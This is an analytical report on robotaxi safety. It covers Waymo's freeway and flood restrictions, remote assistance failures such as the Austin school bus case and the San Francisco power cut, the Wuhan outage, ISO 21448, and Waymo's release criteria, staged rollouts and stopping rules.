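Avoiding the first 14 encounters required giving up about three hours of service each, and avoiding the next five required about 96 hours each. Waymo seems to have made a similar shift between April and May, from restricting certain roads in certain weather to suspending service in entire cities. Even the strictest weather rule would not keep cars away from flooding caused by a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to such flooding.

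A freeway ban keeps driverless cars out of freeway construction zones without relying on the cars to recognise them. The operator doesn't need to know where crews are working, because every freeway is on the map. It can also check position records to see whether any driverless car has used a freeway since the ban began, which is much easier than confirming that new software recognises every arrangement of cones.

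A broad ban also avoids hazards that nobody has identified yet. Keeping cars out of listed construction zones would not have prevented the encounter with the traffic break on Highway 280, but a freeway ban would have. However, a freeway ban also prevents many trips that would have been uneventful.

In June 2026, before the autumn events, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that restrictions tailored to particular hazards are hard to carry out because unexpected situations keep arising. He wrote that Waymo had kept operating after quick fixes for floods, freeway construction and school buses, and then had further incidents with each. He asked why anyone should expect the next quick fix to work.

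The record supports this criticism for narrow restrictions, since the flood limits didn't prevent the events in Atlanta and the April freeway measures didn't prevent those in the Bay Area. The evidence against complete bans is weaker. Nothing in the filings suggests that a driverless car entered a freeway construction zone while the second restriction was in force. The failures happened either under restrictions that were too narrow or after a restriction had ended.

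Koopman also objects that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories and several events spread over weeks or months. This description fits the school bus and construction cases better than the flood case, where Waymo decided on a recall four days after the only event it listed.

### Where the traffic goes instead

A ban on one type of road moves some driving to others. Hogan points out that Waymo's cars have been running mainly on local roads and minor state highways since November. Crews close lanes on those roads too, although traffic is usually slower. The flood restriction has a similar limitation, because Waymo aimed it at higher-speed roads and slower streets can also flood.

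Whether a ban reduces the total number of injuries depends on how the roads compare. Let $d_f$ be the length of a trip by freeway and $d_s$ its length on city streets. Let $r_f$ and $r_s$ be the ordinary injury-crash rates per mile on each, and let $h$ be the extra rate that closed lanes add on freeways. Moving the trip to city streets lowers the expected number of injury crashes only if

$$d_f\,(r_f + h) > d_s\, r_s$$

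Freeways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, so $r_f$ is likely to be lower than $r_s$. Suppose a trip is 10 miles by freeway or 12 miles by city streets, with invented rates of 0.4 injury crashes per million miles on freeways and 0.8 on streets. The ban then prevents injuries only if closed lanes add more than 0.56 injury crashes per million freeway miles, and below that it slightly increases the number of people hurt.

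The eleven autumn events caused no injuries, so $h$ may well be small, but eleven is a small sample. Even if almost one entry in four ended in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. A collision in a closed lane could also be unusually severe, because the car may be travelling at freeway speed and the people in front of it are workers on foot.

The comparison of totals also leaves out who bears the risk. A freeway ban protects a small group of road workers but spreads added risk over everyone on the city streets. Given Koopman's point about concentrated risk, a regulator could reasonably ban freeway driving even if total injuries stayed the same or rose a little. It would be harder to justify keeping the ban for years without measuring what happens on the other roads. Some passengers will also switch to cars with human drivers for trips that have become too slow,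 and the fleet's records will not include the risk of those trips.

New restrictions can also cause problems. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if a police detour directs it onto a highway where it may not drive. It must then disobey the officer, violate the restriction, or stop where it is. The more roads an operator excludes, the more often this will happen.

### What June's evidence could show about October

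An operator that bans freeway driving also stops collecting evidence from driverless freeway trips. During the 37-day pause, Waymo could test its repair in simulation, on closed tracks and with specialists at the wheel, but not in the service where the fault had appeared. Smith raised the same difficulty about floods. Cars that successfully avoid flooded roads collect no data on them, but Smith thinks Waymo needs that data and that getting it probably means a lot of driving, perhaps with people supervising or driving manually.

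By June 25, good tests could have shown that the new software stayed out of the thirteen known construction zones and slowed down if placed inside one. If it also passed 1,000 varied simulations of those scenes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.3% for closures like the simulated ones. That limit wouldn't apply to closures with layouts the engineers had not thought to simulate. For example, a test set made only from the Phoenix ramp closures would not have contained the gaps between cones that mattered in the Bay Area a month later.

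Service after the reopening could provide evidence about closures that nobody had simulated. Cars drove on freeways for 14 weeks, from June 25 to the end of September, and the public accounts of the new recall mention no events in that period. If there were none, the usual calculation gives an upper limit of $3/14$ events per week, or one every 4.7 weeks. A reviewer on September 30 would have had good reason to think the repair had worked.

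Then came eleven events in 40 days, almost two a week and about nine times that limit. Chance is a poor explanation. If events were independent and equally likely on each of the 138 days, the probability that all eleven would fall in the last 40 is

$$\left(\frac{40}{138}\right)^{11} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

The eleven events were not independent, because several cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same cones. But even if they came from only four separate closures, the probability would be about 0.7%.

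So either more of these events happened in the summer than it appears, or something changed. The recall documents count events from October 1, but that doesn't prove there were none before. Waymo may have found earlier events that it considered different, or it may have searched only that period.

If something did change, there are several candidates:

- The cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. This would raise the number of events even with the same software, although it would take a very large increase to explain all of them.
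- The cars may have been different. June's recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, the one then capable of driverless freeway driving. November's covers the sixth generation as well, so sixth-generation cars may have started using freeways in between.
- A later software release may have introduced a regression, as the August 2025 release did with school buses.
- Road crews may have set up closures differently, or worked more often at the hours when the cars were on freeways.

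The public documents don't show which of these is right. The evidence from June could not have ruled out any of them, because it covered only the software, cars and roads in use then. To keep the repair credible, Waymo would have had to recheck it after each new software release and whenever it expanded freeway service or extended it to another type of car.

An operator that can't get conclusive evidence before lifting a restriction can still decide beforehand what would make it reimpose the restriction. Suppose Waymo had set a rule in June that two entries into closed lanes within a month would suspend freeway service again. Eight events occurred between October 1 and November 6, or one every four or five days, so cars would probably have triggered the rule before mid-October. The DMV's mention of earlier restrictions suggests that Waymo took some narrower steps, but its cars were still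 driving on freeways on November 9, when three more entered closed lanes.

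## Remote assistance and safe stopping when the software meets something new

When a driverless car encounters a situation nobody foresaw, it can request help from a remote operator or stop. Often it does both, stopping while it waits for a response.

### How a request works

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other operators described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice while the vehicle keeps doing the driving. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, point out that remote drivers cannot feel the car and have to rely on a screen picture that arrives late.

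According to Waymo's letter, a request goes through these steps:

1. The software comes to something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. A central system assigns the question to a free agent whose training covers that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the situation and answers. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.
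4. In the meantime the car keeps making its own decisions, and in most cases it resolves the question before the answer arrives.
5. If the car still needs the answer, the software decides whether to use it. Waymo designed the software to refuse a suggested path that looks unsafe.
6. The agent returns to the pool, and the system logs the exchange.

Waymo says its remote agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. Requests range from simple checks on whether the cabin is clean to more complex tasks, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. Cars from Motional, another robotaxi company, send a proposed plan with the question. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area.

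Most of the seven companies rule out remote driving. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had never used it outside training. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph.

### Four conditions, and a test of them in Austin

Koopman argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions:

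- The car has to know when to ask.
- The human has to understand the scene, which may include events from before the request.
- The human needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
- The human has to answer correctly, because the car may be unable to catch a mistake in time.

Driving software has difficulty detecting when it needs remote assistance because machine learning models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses without stopping in some of the Austin videos probably didn't request assistance.

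A car moving at 30 mph travels about 3 metres during a 250-millisecond delay, and 67 metres if an agent needs five seconds to understand the scene. Koopman thinks that complex scenes may take tens of seconds or longer. Remote assistance is therefore useful mainly when the car can wait for help.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote assistance agent gave it a wrong answer, though it could have kept waiting. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was empty and driving east on a 35 mph street in clear daylight when it came to a school bus loading children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After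 a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on.

The car met the first condition, since it stopped and sent the remote agent the right question. It also had time, and a correct answer would have kept it in place. The agent answered incorrectly, but it is unclear whether they misunderstood the scene or made a slip. The NTSB doesn't describe what the agent could see. If it was a still image, it might have caught a flashing light between flashes, although that wouldn't explain missing the stop arms.

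Every company told Senator Edward J. Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. But when the software's uncertainty prompts a factual question to the agent, the car has little basis for rejecting the answer.

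Suppose the software was 80% sure that the bus's signals were active, and agents get such questions right 99 times in 100. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.99} \approx 4\%$$

Software that weighs the evidence sensibly would then mostly trust the agent's answer. Even if its confidence had been 99% beforehand, the answer would lower it to 50%.

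Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and a stop arm stays out much longer than a signal takes to arrive.

A more promising safeguard would be for the operator to require a second agent to confirm every "no" about a school bus, because a wrong "no" sends the car past children, while a wrong "yes" only delays it. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. The gain would be smaller if both were looking at the same unclear picture. Waymo already withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained, but this can't stop the car that received the wrong answer.

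### When stopping does harm

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, and after most collisions it is better than blocking traffic. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) cites a crash investigation report that found no hardware or software failure. The car had detected both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but its model of the scene after the crash was inaccurate. It therefore pulled over, which would have been reasonable after a different crash.

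California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her while pulling over. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind.

Staying put can't be the rule for every crash, because a car that never moves may block an ambulance or sit in a fast lane. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under or against the car, $H_m$ the harm if it then moves, and $H_s$ the expected harm from staying. Moving is better only if

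$$p \, H_m < H_s$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as the expected harm of blocking the lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when it is at least 99.99% sure that nobody is under it. A human driver would get out and look, but a remote assistant can't, and Koopman lists "something under the vehicle's tires" among the things an assistant may need to know about. According to Waymo's letter, its cars are supposed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed the collision. The letter doesn't explain how the cars first rule out a person underneath.

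### The San Francisco power cut

Both fallbacks are less reliable when many cars need them at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and the spike in requests created a backlog. The cars stood still while they waited, some of them in intersections.

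The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator of robotaxi services. Waymo had disclosed that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. The other 4% would be about 64 stoppages, which fits Waymo's later statement in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

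At a conference with the regulator, Waymo said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Fire department records list three. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to let other units in, a second car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to another fire. But SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents, because staff put emergency work ahead of documenting problems with robotaxis.

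The city also had trouble getting the cars moved. The backup for a stuck car was Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the city's emergency dispatchers called 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests during the power cut had slowed the hotline as well as remote assistance.

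Suspending the service didn't clear the streets quickly. Waymo says it suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, that they might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have had no good system for handling more requests than its staff could answer (Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Waymo's account supports the third explanation. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents who answered requests in the order they arrived might have been helping cars that still couldn't move. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software.

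Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the city's supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, without giving numbers. Fewer requests for remote help mean a shorter queue, but the software now makes more decisions on its own at dark signals. This is a clear improvement if those decisions are good. If the software is overconfident, however, the update has replaced stopped cars with risky crossings, which are harder to notice before one goes wrong.

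### Wuhan and later stoppages

On March 31, 2026, cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). No injuries were reported, but some passengers were stuck for hours, and videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

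The commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) attributes the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. This is plausible, but by early September Baidu had still not published a cause or described its repairs (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). Service resumed in August, at first in three districts (凤凰网, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). China had also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, until July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026).

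If the commentary is right, extra assistants would have made no difference in Wuhan, because the cars couldn't contact them. Each car would have needed to find a safe place to stop by itself. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. A developer can test this by cutting the connection to one car, but the test should also cover many cars in the same streets, because there may not be enough empty kerb space for all of them.

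Two later events in San Francisco had other causes. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Some ran out of charge and blocked the road, and a remote agent's advice can't move a car with an empty battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Waymo reduced its fleet in advance of a storm on November 18 and paused service at about 11 a.m., but two cars still got stuck (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Reducing the fleet in advance limits how many cars can fail together, even when nobody knows exactly what will go wrong.

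### How many assistants a fleet needs

If $N$ cars each make $r$ requests an hour and each request takes $m$ minutes of an assistant's time, the average number of busy assistants is

$$A = \frac{N \, r \, m}{60}$$

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs remote assistance once an hour for one minute, the fleet keeps about 17 assistants busy. If each car needs help ten times an hour for two minutes each time, it takes about 333 assistants.

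An operator needs somewhat more staff than this average, because requests bunch together by chance. Under the standard model of a call centre, cars in the first example would wait nearly three minutes on average with 17 assistants and about six seconds with 20. A few spare assistants are enough on an ordinary day but don't help much in a power cut, when all the cars have the same problem.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose all 70 had worked only on the 829 cars in the San Francisco power cut, each car had requested help after every six minutes of driving, and each request had taken two minutes. The agents would have finished 35 requests a minute and needed almost 24 minutes to serve every car once. Each car would have waited about 16 minutes per request. Avoiding the queue would have taken more than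 200 agents. The request rate is invented, and the real one was probably much lower, since the cars had only 1,593 long stoppages in 11 hours.

The public can't replace the invented rate with a real one, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Their other disclosures, in the letters and in follow-up answers that Markey's office published, vary a great deal:

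| Company | Assistants | Location | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Not disclosed | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Not disclosed | United States | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | United States | At worst 333 ms |
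| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Waymo's figures do give a rough upper limit on how often its cars use remote agents. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, and 70 agents have 252,000 seconds of working time in an hour, which is less than 11 seconds per mile. If an average request takes 30 seconds, the cars can use agents at most about once every three miles. The true rate must be lower because agents also wait for work, but the limit is too high to show whether the cars need help rarely or often.

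Waymo says that requests for remote assistance per mile have fallen and that publishing the rate would help competitors. It also argues that the raw number means little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests sent and the number of answers used. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This suggests progress with obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

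### Do assistants only advise?

The companies say that assistants have no safety-critical role in driving, because the software does all the steering and braking, avoids collisions without help, and can reject their suggestions. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that the programme follows industry best practice and counts as assistance rather than remote driving.

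Koopman replies that companies use assistants when the software has low confidence in a decision, such as whether a traffic light is red. These decisions affect safety regardless of who is steering, so Koopman rejects the description of assistants as a "phone a friend" option. Koopman doesn't think robotaxis are currently viable for general use without this help, and wants companies to plan for surges in demand before a hurricane or an earthquake causes one.

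The companies' argument is strongest for collision avoidance, which happens too fast for a distant human to help. It is much weaker when remote assistants answer wrongly or late. In Austin, the car did all the driving but still broke the law because an assistant in Michigan gave it a wrong one-word answer. In San Francisco, the waiting cars may have been safe for anyone inside them, but the ambulance was still late.

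Smith says a system that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Smith has also pushed for the J3016 standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, which a Level 4 system must reach by itself. Without such requirements, a developer can classify almost any stop as a success.

If remote assistants are part of the safety system, the developer's safety case needs claims about them, with indicators such as the share of wrong answers and the longest waits. Waymo already measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, so it has some of the data. But 1,593 long stoppages in one afternoon and evening barely change a yearly average, so a limit on stoppages as a condition for release would also have to cover the worst hours.

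## What a release must show before it is approved

Remote assistance and safe stopping limit the harm when the software encounters a new situation, but a reviewer has to approve the release before anyone knows what that situation will be. The software almost certainly still contains dangerous faults that nobody has found. The decision therefore depends on how much danger probably remains and whether the company would notice a fault before it hurt many people.

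### Known and unknown dangers

ISO 21448, the international standard for this problem, deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that ISO 21448 covers both incomplete specifications and limits of the technology, such as the range of a sensor. Either kind of weakness leads to dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, known in the standard as triggering conditions.

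The standard sorts the scenarios a car may meet into four areas, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes how a scenario moves through the areas. A simulator generates a layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit. The scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 because engineers now know about it. It moves to area 1 once they have developed a remedy and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

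Nobody can count the scenarios left in area 3, so the standard uses a limit on risk instead. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the procedure. Engineers specify the system, list the hazards, and set an *acceptance criterion*, which is the highest residual risk they will accept from a given dangerous behaviour. They look for weaknesses and triggering conditions and change the design where necessary. Then they test the known hazardous scenarios and explore unknown ones, mainly by driving on real roads. If the results support an argument that the risk is acceptable, they recommend release. Monitoring after release must check, among other things, whether the estimate of residual risk was accurate.

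The acceptance criterion doesn't specify a test, so engineers translate it into a *validation target*, a test result that would show that the car meets it. The standard's example is automatic emergency braking that brakes for no reason and causes a rear-end crash. If human drivers cover $M$ miles a year and have $A$ rear-end crashes, they drive $B = M/A$ miles per crash, and the braking system should do no worse. With invented figures of 300 billion miles and 1.5 million crashes, $B$ is 200,000 miles. A safety factor of 2 raises the requirement to 400,000 miles between false alarms. To show this with 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 1.2 million miles without a false alarm, by the usual calculation for a test with no failures.

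The same method fails for a driverless car's most serious risks, because fatal crashes are so rare that it would require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed published ways to reduce this mileage and concluded that each has gaps and none can fully replace tests on real roads.

The procedure's overall aim is the *absence of unreasonable risk*, which is how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 define safety. A risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit. Engineers can choose among several benchmarks for their acceptance criteria, and a car can meet one but fail another. For example, they can require that the car be no more dangerous than human drivers, that it be at least as good as a comparable system already in use, or that its makers have reduced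 the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can find and deal with enough scenarios to reach this state before the first release. With a heavy tail of rare hazards, that may be impossible. The standard does provide for improvement after release, but as a way to handle new hazards in a car that was already acceptably safe.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

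The most detailed public account of how a company makes this decision comes from Waymo. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate release. They all work at Waymo, so this is the company's description of its own process. Seven of the criteria are fairly standard safety engineering:

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
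|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and reduced each risk that exceeds its target |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and how risky the failures are |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car performs in staged conflicts that other road users start |
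| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law in tests and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | All the evidence about pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders, taken together |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly do |

In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman considers this model too simple because it covers only the response once a conflict is visible. A careful driver would slow down near a crowd before anyone stepped into the road. This matters for rare problems because slowing down early also helps against dangers the driver hasn't identified.

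The traffic-law criterion includes targets for selected behaviours, measured per mile or per encounter. Favarò and colleagues don't list these behaviours, so it is unclear whether stopping for school buses was one of them when Waymo released the software with the school bus regression.

The other five criteria bear more directly on rare problems. For *predicted collision risk*, reviewers compare the expected collisions per million miles at each severity level with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions and near collisions from testing and earlier service with simulated variations of them. Reviewers also check whether the new release does worse than earlier ones and look separately at particular types of interaction. However, the prediction doesn't account for types of events that have never occurred or been simulated.

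The *high severity assessment* comes closest to estimating area 3. It covers scenarios with a high potential for injury. Reviewers check how many of the foreseeable scenarios the tests cover and how the car performs in them. They also judge how well the company is reducing the unknown part, for example from the rate at which it still discovers new scenarios of this kind. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen types uses the same reasoning.

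For instance, if two new high-severity scenarios appeared in the last 10 million miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter another about every nine days on average. With only two discoveries, this rate is very uncertain, and its 95% upper limit is about 2.5 a week. Most of these encounters would probably end without injury, but the reviewer would know to expect more discoveries after release and roughly how often.

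A low discovery rate is reassuring only if the search is still broad, because the rate also falls when cars keep driving the same streets or analysts sort new events into old categories. Waymo prioritises high-severity scenarios by frequency, with a threshold that the paper gives only as "X%". This is sensible for allocating engineers' time, but very rare scenarios may never reach the threshold.

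*Impeded progress* concerns cars that stop or slow down improperly. Waymo calls it a stop if the car recovers and a stranding if somebody has to retrieve it. Reviewers check the predicted rates of stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and cars that can't finish a trip against targets. They also estimate how many collisions the stops will cause. The targets depend on the planned size of the fleet, which matters because a thousand cars can block a district in a way that ten can't. However, a rate per mile treats stops as separate events, whereas hundreds of cars stopped for the same reason during the San Francisco power cut.

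Under *risk management*, engineers look for differences between what the car should do and what it is likely to do. If a risk remains above "very low" after mitigation, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline, and somebody has to review and approve it. Reviewers look at the number of open issues and missed deadlines. A release can therefore go into service with known problems if the company has assessed and temporarily accepted them.

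The last criterion, *field safety*, requires the company to monitor continuously for sources of risk that are new or that it has not accepted, and to be able to respond immediately, if necessary by suspending the service. Reviewers assess how well this monitoring and response programme works, not how the car drives. This may be the most important of the twelve criteria for undiscovered problems, because it is the only one that can catch a fault the others have missed.

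### How the decision works

Waymo's reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement rather than adding them into a score, and no criterion automatically takes precedence. Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked releases or led to restrictions on cars already in service.

Each criterion has an owner, who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board approves the targets before each review begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. A separate team within Waymo writes the safety case, in which it examines whether the whole process is sound. The Safety Board also decides on recalls, so it judges defects in releases it approved.

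The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo examines but not how good the results have to be.

The board approves a release only for a stated vehicle, software, ODD, set of cities and deployment size. It can adjust each of these to control risk. It might exclude dense fog from the ODD, release the software to a few cars first, limit the total mileage, or assign fewer miles to a city where conditions are less certain. For example, two cities may both have rain within the permitted range, but one may get far more of it near the limit.

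A mileage limit reduces the harm an undiscovered fault can do, though it doesn't make the car safer per mile. If reviewers are confident that serious failures happen no more than once in 5 million miles, a fleet limited to 500,000 miles has at most about a 10% chance of having one. Without a limit, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week might have its first serious failure within nine days.

### Requalifying after a change

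Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies the same analysis to new areas, new vehicle platforms and "safety-relevant" software updates, but doesn't explain how the company decides which updates are safety-relevant. The school bus regression came from a change in how the software predicted other road users' movements, which had no obvious connection with school buses. It would be safer to treat every change to driving software as safety-relevant until an analysis shows otherwise.

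That *impact analysis* relies on traceability, which Nouri and colleagues consider essential after any modification. How much evidence a change invalidates depends on its type:

| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected map | Everything unrelated to that place | Driving at the changed place |
| New written driving rule | Tests of perception and hardware | Scenes where the rule applies or might apply by mistake |
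| Retrained perception network | Tests of hardware | All perception tests and a broad sample of complete drives |
| New sensors | Traffic-law requirements, incident procedures | Tests of perception, hardware and fallbacks |
| New city | Tests in conditions that both cities share | Local laws, layouts, weather and driving customs |

Engineers then run regression tests, which compare the old and new versions on the same scenes. They need to compare the results scene by scene, because a lower total can hide new failures. For example, if the old version fails in 200 of 100,000 scenes and the new one fails in 150, the new version may have fixed 110 failures and introduced 60 others. Someone should examine those 60 before release, starting with the most dangerous, since they may share a cause that will appear much more often on the road than in the tests.

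Waymo also prepares a "hillclimbing report", a set of frequently measured indicators that show whether each update moves performance in the intended direction. These indicators are useful for noticing gradual change, but they can't reveal a new fault in something they don't measure.

The reviewer also has to decide how much of the fleet's earlier record still counts. Waymo uses data from older releases if they remain "behaviorally relevant", and accepts that this may reduce confidence in the prediction. The paper has no formula for the reduction. A company could at least record which software version produced each result, so that reviewers can see how much of the case for a new release depends on results from older versions.

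### Staged rollout and stopping rules

Favarò and colleagues describe a gradual rollout with a plan fixed in advance for each release and extra monitoring at the start. They don't publish a plan, but it might look like this for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week:

| Stage | Share of fleet | Duration | Total miles by the end | Frequency of fault that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
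| 1 | 1% | 1 week | 40,000 | More than one per 13,000 miles |
| 2 | 10% | 2 weeks | 840,000 | More than one per 280,000 miles |
| 3 | 50% | 2 weeks | 4.84 million | More than one per 1.6 million miles |

A fault that appears on average once every 1.2 million miles, about as often as Waymo's school bus citations, would have a 50% chance of appearing by the end of stage 2 and a 98% chance by the end of stage 3. These figures assume that the monitoring would detect the fault and that schools were open. A fault that appears on average once every 20 million miles would still have a 78% chance of not appearing by the end of stage 3.

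A stopping rule states in advance what will end the rollout. One event may be enough if it is as serious as driving into a closed lane. For more common events, the rule has to allow for chance. If a certain type of near miss normally happens once in 200,000 miles, the cars in stage 2 would have about two a week. Stopping the rollout at six in a week would cause a false alarm in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the update had tripled the rate, the rule would have about an 80% chance of stopping the rollout within the two weeks.

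The company must also be able to restore the previous version quickly. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone reverses it. Predictions based on past crash rates usually assume that failures are independent, so they omit this danger.

### Urgent fixes

When a fault is already endangering people, the full review can do harm by delaying the repair, but a hurried repair may introduce another fault. Nouri and colleagues cite an aircraft maker that put speed and competitiveness ahead of thorough safety work when it modified an existing model. People died, and authorities grounded the model worldwide.

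Let $h$ be the expected harm per week from the known fault, and $w$ the number of weeks that further testing would take. Let $p$ be the probability that this testing would catch a new fault in the repair, and $H$ the harm which that new fault would otherwise do. Further testing is worthwhile if

$$p\,H > w\,h$$

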